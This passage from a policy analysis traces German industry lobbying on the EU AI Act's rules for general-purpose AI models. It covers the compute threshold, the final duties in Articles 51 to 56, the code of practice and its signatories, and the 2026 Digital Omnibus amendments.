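The final Act kept the tiers. As *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains, all providers of GPAI models have obligations, and those whose models pose systemic risks have more. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the upper tier. A provider can argue that its model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the upper tier, based on criteria such as its number of parameters, training data, benchmark results, number of users and reach in the EU market. The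 Act presumes this reach once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users. The Commission can change the threshold without amending the whole Act.

Later models showed how rough the number is. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, yet in DeepSeek's own tests V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that the protein model belongs in the upper tier, even though its training took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

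The threshold also became outdated quickly. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) believed that only GPT-4 exceeded it, but by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. A limit meant for a few exceptional models had come to cover a good part of the industry, much as Wintergerst had predicted of fixed rules.

So he was right that computation doesn't measure risk, though it has the practical advantage that the developer knows the figure before releasing the model. Stanford CRFM preferred to go by a model's impact on society, and suggested counting its paying customers, the applications built on it, their users, or the queries it receives. The number of paying customers is the only one of these figures that every developer knows directly, and none of them is known until after release. All four measure use, which was Bitkom's own test of risk,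 and they would still have divided foundation models into two tiers. The weakness of model size as a criterion was a reason to add better criteria, as the final Act did, rather than to have no upper tier.

### What other German AI companies accepted

Smaller German AI companies were less opposed to statutory duties than Bitkom. In a statement published on 30 November, the German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 AI companies, agreed with the three governments that the Act should concentrate on applications, and it opposed tiers defined by computing power. But it also wanted "a clearly specified and defined list of minimum requirements" for a defined set of model developers, and it supported the Commission's idea of giving these developers obligations towards the companies that build on their models.

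The association's reasoning was commercial. Without proper documentation, a small company using a model for a high-risk purpose faces a liability risk it can't manage. It may avoid the model, or buy from a developer rich enough to promise to cover its customers' legal costs, which would favour the largest American companies. Poor documentation could therefore harm the European developers that lighter rules were supposed to help. Neither of Wintergerst's statements addresses this problem.

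The European AI Forum went further on 24 October, in a statement with three developers, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. It rejected computing power as a criterion, and overstated its case by claiming that computing power had no correlation with capability. But it proposed two tiers of its own, based on openness. All developers would have to document their models, including known risks and environmental impact, and do internal red-teaming. Those that published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. The rest would need outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards.

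Aleph Alpha thus endorsed mandatory external tests for closed models in the same month that its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said foundational technology needed no regulation. The joint statement may have been a tactical compromise, and its trade-secret exceptions could have let a company call itself open while publishing little. Even so, Aleph Alpha, a German model developer represented on Bitkom's board, had publicly supported duties that Bitkom called unworkable.

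### Did Bitkom influence the proposal?

The governments' non-paper and Bitkom's papers share a central idea, and Bitkom published it first. On 9 October, Bitkom also called on France and Germany to work together in the trilogues for the best possible conditions for AI developers. But in its October paper, Bitkom already welcomed similar moves by the German government and by a group of states including France, so at least some officials agreed with Bitkom before that paper appeared.

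The German government seems to have made up its mind between late August and mid-November. In a parliamentary answer of 25 August, the Bundesregierung (2023) rejected a blanket high-risk label for generative AI but was still considering what to require of it. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), the economy ministry's Anna Christmann told the digital committee on 15 November that the government's position was very clear, and that it wanted to separate the use of models from their development and regulate development through transparency rules. Bitkom's July paper came early enough to have affected this decision, but so did lobbying by many other companies.

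Microsoft, for example, had urged the Commission in March to base regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The best-documented German contacts are Aleph Alpha's. Corporate Europe Observatory counts twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including ones with Scholz, Habeck and the digital minister, Volker Wissing. Andrulis also attended the cabinet's retreat in August. In lobbying papers that the campaign group LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate only the applications of models. Aleph Alpha had considerable access, but this doesn't prove the meetings changed anyone's mind.

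The German AI Association also appears in ministry records from April. The economy ministry invited it to open a round table on large AI models, and planned to include executives from ten large listed companies and start-ups such as Aleph Alpha. Neither the planning memo, BMWK's *Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), nor the briefing, BMWK's *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), mentions Bitkom. In the briefing, officials worried about dependence on American models and cited the association's study, which found that 73 percent of large models came from the United States and 15 percent from China. Reinhard Brandl, an opposition member, used the same two figures in the digital committee in November. The association's figures had evidently circulated, but the round table was about investment and competitiveness, and the AI Act hardly came up in the ministry's preparations.

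Bitkom had access to ministers. *Digitalminister Wissing* (Bitkom, 2023) reports that Wissing appeared on Wintergerst's podcast on 1 December and called for measured regulation of AI, but by then the non-paper was two weeks old. Lobbyists had to list individual legislative projects in the German lobby register only from March 2024, so the register doesn't help with 2023. Two of Bitkom's entries from 2024, *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* and *Konkretisierung des AI Acts auf EU-Ebene*, concern implementing the finished Act. The EU's Transparency Register covers lobbying of the EU institutions, not of German ministries.

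It is unclear from these records whether Bitkom influenced the German government. The idea of a code of conduct for models is especially hard to trace to Bitkom, since none of the five proposals in its October paper was for such a code. Google had asked for voluntary codes that month, and the G7 had just agreed on one. Bitkom appears to have followed the three governments on self-regulation.

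## The December 2023 agreement and Bitkom's response

The negotiators chose statutory duties on models, with codes to explain how developers could meet them, although Bitkom and the three governments had wanted codes instead of such duties. They settled this part of the Act in the first 22 hours of the final trilogue, according to Agence Europe, which wrote that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The Parliament did prevail on the principle, since the law now addresses model developers directly, but most developers got far fewer duties than Article 28b would have given them. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a tiered approach that the Spanish presidency had proposed in October ended the deadlock.

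### The final rules for models

The rules are in Articles 51 to 56. Article 51 defines which models pose systemic risk, with the 10^25 threshold as one of several tests, and Article 52 covers how developers notify the Commission of such models. Articles 53 to 55 set out the duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces the duties for GPAI models in general, and Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* adds those for models with systemic risk.

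| Duty of the developer | Most GPAI models | Open-source models without systemic risk | All models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
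| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation describes the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The developer hands it over only when a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, requests it. Companies that build on the model get separate information, which must explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough for them to comply with the Act. The developer may protect its trade secrets. Its copyright policy must respect rightholders' opt-outs, and its summary of the training content follows an AI Office template. Bitkom had opposed both the summary and the template.

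In the exam-grading case, OpenAI must therefore give the downstream company information about GPT-4. But Article 53 doesn't require OpenAI to find out whether GPT-4 marks essays by non-native speakers too harshly. For ordinary models, the negotiators dropped the Parliament's duties to examine training data for bias, mitigate risks, run a quality management system and register the model. They reduced the energy-saving duty to a requirement to state energy consumption in the technical documentation.

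To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. A company that builds on such a model can examine it, but has no right to the fuller information that Article 53 requires from other developers.

Under Article 56, the AI Office invites developers to help draw up codes of practice, with support from civil society, academics and downstream companies if they wish to contribute. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that neither signs an approved code nor follows a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission could have imposed common rules if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* records. By contrast, the code in the three governments' plan would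 have carried no penalties at first.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine model developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025, such as GPT-4, have until August 2027 to comply.

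### Rohleder's statement of 9 December

Bitkom published a statement by its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, within hours of the deal. In the English version, Rohleder called the agreement "a political showcase success at the expense of the economy and society" (Bitkom, 2023). His reasons are specific enough to compare with the law, though the verdict itself can't be checked.

He said that the EU would regulate GPAI models "as a technology in themselves", regardless of the application, and had needlessly departed from the risk-based approach. He was right that the rules apply regardless of the application. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 attach to a model once its developer places it on the market, whatever a particular customer does with it. The lawmakers accepted part of Bitkom's reasoning. They concede in a recital, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, that people may understand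 a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, or once deployers interact with it.

Whether the EU had abandoned the risk-based approach depends on the definition of risk. The Act puts heavier duties on riskier models, but it defines risk by a model's capabilities and reach, while Bitkom meant the risk of a specific use. The duty to inform downstream companies, which Bitkom had been prepared to accept in July, fits its approach quite well because it helps those companies comply with the rules for their particular uses. Rohleder's objection has more force against Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from the use of a model even though they can't know every use.

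He also said that the compromise "interferes deeply with the technology". It interferes little with most models, since a developer can meet Article 53 largely with documents and a copyright policy. Respecting opt-outs limits the training data, but rightholders could already opt out before the Act. Article 55 can force changes to a model or how the developer releases it, but it applies only to the upper tier.

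Rohleder welcomed codes of practice as a "proven" form of mandatory self-regulation, though no such code for AI models had yet been in operation long enough to show whether it worked. He complained that the codes would cover only a small proportion of the requirements and that most were "rigidly set out in the law itself". The final text doesn't support this, because Article 56 directs the AI Office to aim for codes that cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, which are nearly all the substantive duties on models. Rohleder was speaking before a final text existed, and he may have been relying on the Parliament's announcement of the deal, which mentioned codes only for models with systemic risk. He was right that the codes don't replace the statutory duties, since a developer must still document its model even though it can choose how.

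That leaves his warning that the law could not adapt to new technology. The Commission can change several things by delegated act, a follow-up rule that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects:

- the thresholds for systemic risk, along with the benchmarks and indicators that supplement them;
- the lists of what the technical documentation and the information for downstream companies must contain;
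- the methods for measuring and calculating certain figures in the documentation, such as energy consumption.

The Commission cannot add or remove a duty in this way, so the list of duties is as rigid as Rohleder said. But most of the duties are broad. For example, Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and what counts as state of the art will change without any amendment. This flexibility has limits, since the Commission had still not changed the threshold in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, two years after the Act entered into force.

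### How other associations reacted

DIGITALEUROPE, the European umbrella association to which Bitkom belongs, made much the same complaint. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said in *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) that a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had upended the risk-based approach. The Parliament had in fact adopted its rules for these models six months earlier. Bonefeld-Dahl expected companies to spend money on lawyers instead of AI engineers, and worried most about small software firms.

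Unlike Bitkom, DIGITALEUROPE also cited a figure, putting the cost of compliance for a company with 50 employees at around 300,000 euros. The figure came from a study supporting the impact assessment for the Commission's 2021 proposal, which contained no duties for GPAI models. It may be a fair guide to the cost of other parts of the Act, but not to the cost of the new model rules.

On 10 December the German AI Association welcomed the deal as a step towards legal certainty. It thought the agreement largely followed the Spanish presidency's recent proposals and was in some respects lighter than the Parliament's position. It still disliked the computing threshold and found many of the additional criteria for systemic risk too vague. Robert Kilian, a member of its board, wanted to examine the rules on sharing information with downstream companies, because he thought AI would be widely used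 in industry only if the burden was shared fairly.

Both German associations had opposed tiers based on computing power, so their different verdicts probably reflect what each expected from the rest of the law. Many of the German AI Association's members depend on information from larger developers. A similar split appeared at the European level. Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, predicted an exodus of European AI companies and talent. Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs, expected the provisions for smaller companies to strengthen Europe's start-ups. The consumer organisation BEUC thought the deal left virtual assistants "basically unregulated".

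### From the principle to the details

Wintergerst was milder than Rohleder when the German government prepared to approve the compromise. On 30 January 2024, Bitkom (2024) quoted him as saying that approval could improve the legal certainty companies urgently needed, if authorities interpreted the Act well and weighed the opportunities of AI as well as its risks. He didn't mention the rules for models.

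Three days later, when the member states' ambassadors voted, Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom's executive board said that the Act in its current form would "hardly provide more legal certainty". In the statement, which Euro Security carried, she repeated that the "rigid and far-reaching requirements" for GPAI models departed unnecessarily from the risk-based approach. She also complained that the Act duplicated or contradicted existing rules for medical devices and machinery. Dehmel and Wintergerst agreed that much depended on implementation, but she was clearly less hopeful.

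By 13 March, the day of the Parliament's final vote, Bitkom was focusing on how the AI Office would apply the rules. Wintergerst asked the office to keep the requirements for GPAI models practical and light on bureaucracy (Bitkom, 2024). He added that only 13 percent of German companies used AI and 3 percent made central use of generative AI. Those figures date from well before the duties for GPAI models applied, so the duties can't explain the low use, although uncertainty about the coming law might have contributed.

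In April 2025, Bitkom and 14 other associations signed *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), which called the third draft of the code of practice "encouraging - but still insufficient". They objected to heavy reporting obligations and to legal uncertainty for companies that fine-tune models, or train existing models further for their own purposes. They also wanted the code to keep to the "carefully crafted balance" of the AI Act. Bitkom had complained in December 2023 that the law was too rigid and that the codes would cover too little of it, but now it was citing the law to argue for limits on the code. When Bitkom praised self-regulation in 2023, it had not allowed for the fact that a code written with many groups can end up more demanding than the industry would like.

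In June 2025, Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* (2025) proposed changes to the Act itself. Bitkom did not ask lawmakers to abolish the duties on models. It wanted them to do the following:

- treat a company that modifies a model as a GPAI provider only if the changes are substantial and produce a new general-purpose model;
- review the threshold values for GPAI models every year and those for systemic risk every six months;
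- in the long term, supplement or replace the computing threshold with a direct assessment of dangerous capabilities;
- give developers that sign the code more time to implement it, because it was late.

The third request is hard to reconcile with Bitkom's October 2023 claim that meaningful regulation of models in advance was impossible. Bitkom now accepted that lawmakers could classify models by their capabilities once evaluation methods and benchmarks had improved. Its examples of dangerous capabilities were offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, and the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

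Elsewhere in the paper, Bitkom asked lawmakers to delete Article 92(3) because it allowed the Commission to demand source code. Bitkom feared leaks and doubted that authorities could protect the code. But the paragraph also lets the Commission request access to a GPAI model by other means, such as a programming interface. If lawmakers had deleted it, the Commission would have depended much more heavily on what developers told it about their models.

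The Lobbyregister's *Anpassung des AI Acts* (2025) records that Bitkom also sent a 19-page paper, apparently this one, to the parliamentary groups in the Bundestag on 17 June.

### The code of practice and its signatories

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, with proposals from more than 1,000 interested parties. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of GPAI models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk.

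Dehmel's response on the same day was mixed. According to Bitkom (2025), the code offered a chance of legal certainty and was simpler and closer to the statute than the early drafts. Bitkom approved of the safety rules because they focused on results and let developers choose their methods. It criticized the duty to search continuously for conceivable risks from the most powerful models, particularly risks to fundamental rights and society, for which it saw few established assessment methods. Bitkom had made the same argument about unforeseeable uses in 2023, but now applied it to one requirement for the most powerful models.

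Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) later listed 21 developers that had signed the whole code, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and European developers such as Aleph Alpha, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Meta declined to sign, and no major Chinese developer is listed. The Act's duties apply to all developers that place models on the EU market, whether or not they signed.

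Signing has practical advantages. The AI Office told developers that it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories kept to the code (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company likes the rules, but it suggests the company thinks it can tolerate them.

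### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, on 19 November 2025. Wintergerst found it insufficient. He criticised the AI part for leaving it unclear how the rules would suit individual sectors such as industry, health care and finance (Bitkom, 2025). When negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, Dehmel praised the longer deadlines for high-risk systems and the removal of duplicate checks for machinery (Bitkom, 2026). She wanted the same treatment for medical devices and radio equipment. Neither Wintergerst nor Dehmel mentioned the duties on models in these statements.

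The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 as they were, and it adopted none of the changes to the model rules that Bitkom had proposed in June 2025. It did make some smaller changes that affect model developers:

- The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity across the EU. The lawmakers explained that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a developer complies with the law.
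- Developers may process sensitive personal data, such as information on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. They have no duty to do so.
- A company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must now agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The original article named AI systems, tools and components, but not models.

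The last change would help the exam-grading company, which could cite a specific legal basis when asking OpenAI for technical access. But the company will have to wait, because the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk uses in education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Bitkom had asked for a delay of at least 24 months and got 16. The rules for models already apply while most of the rules for high-risk uses do not, which is almost the reverse of what Bitkom wanted in 2023.

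Rohleder had warned that changing the Act would be difficult. The Omnibus took just over eight months from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, while the original Act took more than three years. That is still slow compared with how often new models are released, but lawmakers could evidently move faster when they agreed that something needed changing.

### The 2023 warnings in practice

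Bitkom's fear that the rules would catch companies merely using AI has so far proved mostly unfounded. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that fine-tunes GPT-4 to grade exams would use far less. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects that the "vast majority" of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. But the Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question, so Bitkom still had some reason to want the rule in the Act itself.

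The warning that strict rules would drive developers out of Europe is harder to judge. The signatures of Aleph Alpha, Mistral and the large American companies suggest that model duties as such would not make them leave. But the signatures don't refute Bitkom's 2023 warning, which was largely about Article 28b, because the final duties are much lighter for most developers. They also don't show how many start-ups chose not to train a model at all. The Commission has been able to fine developers for only four months, so the first year of the duties is a poor guide to what they will cost once the Commission enforces them. Cost was always the strongest part of Bitkom's case for small developers, yet its detailed 2025 simplification paper does not estimate what the model duties cost them.
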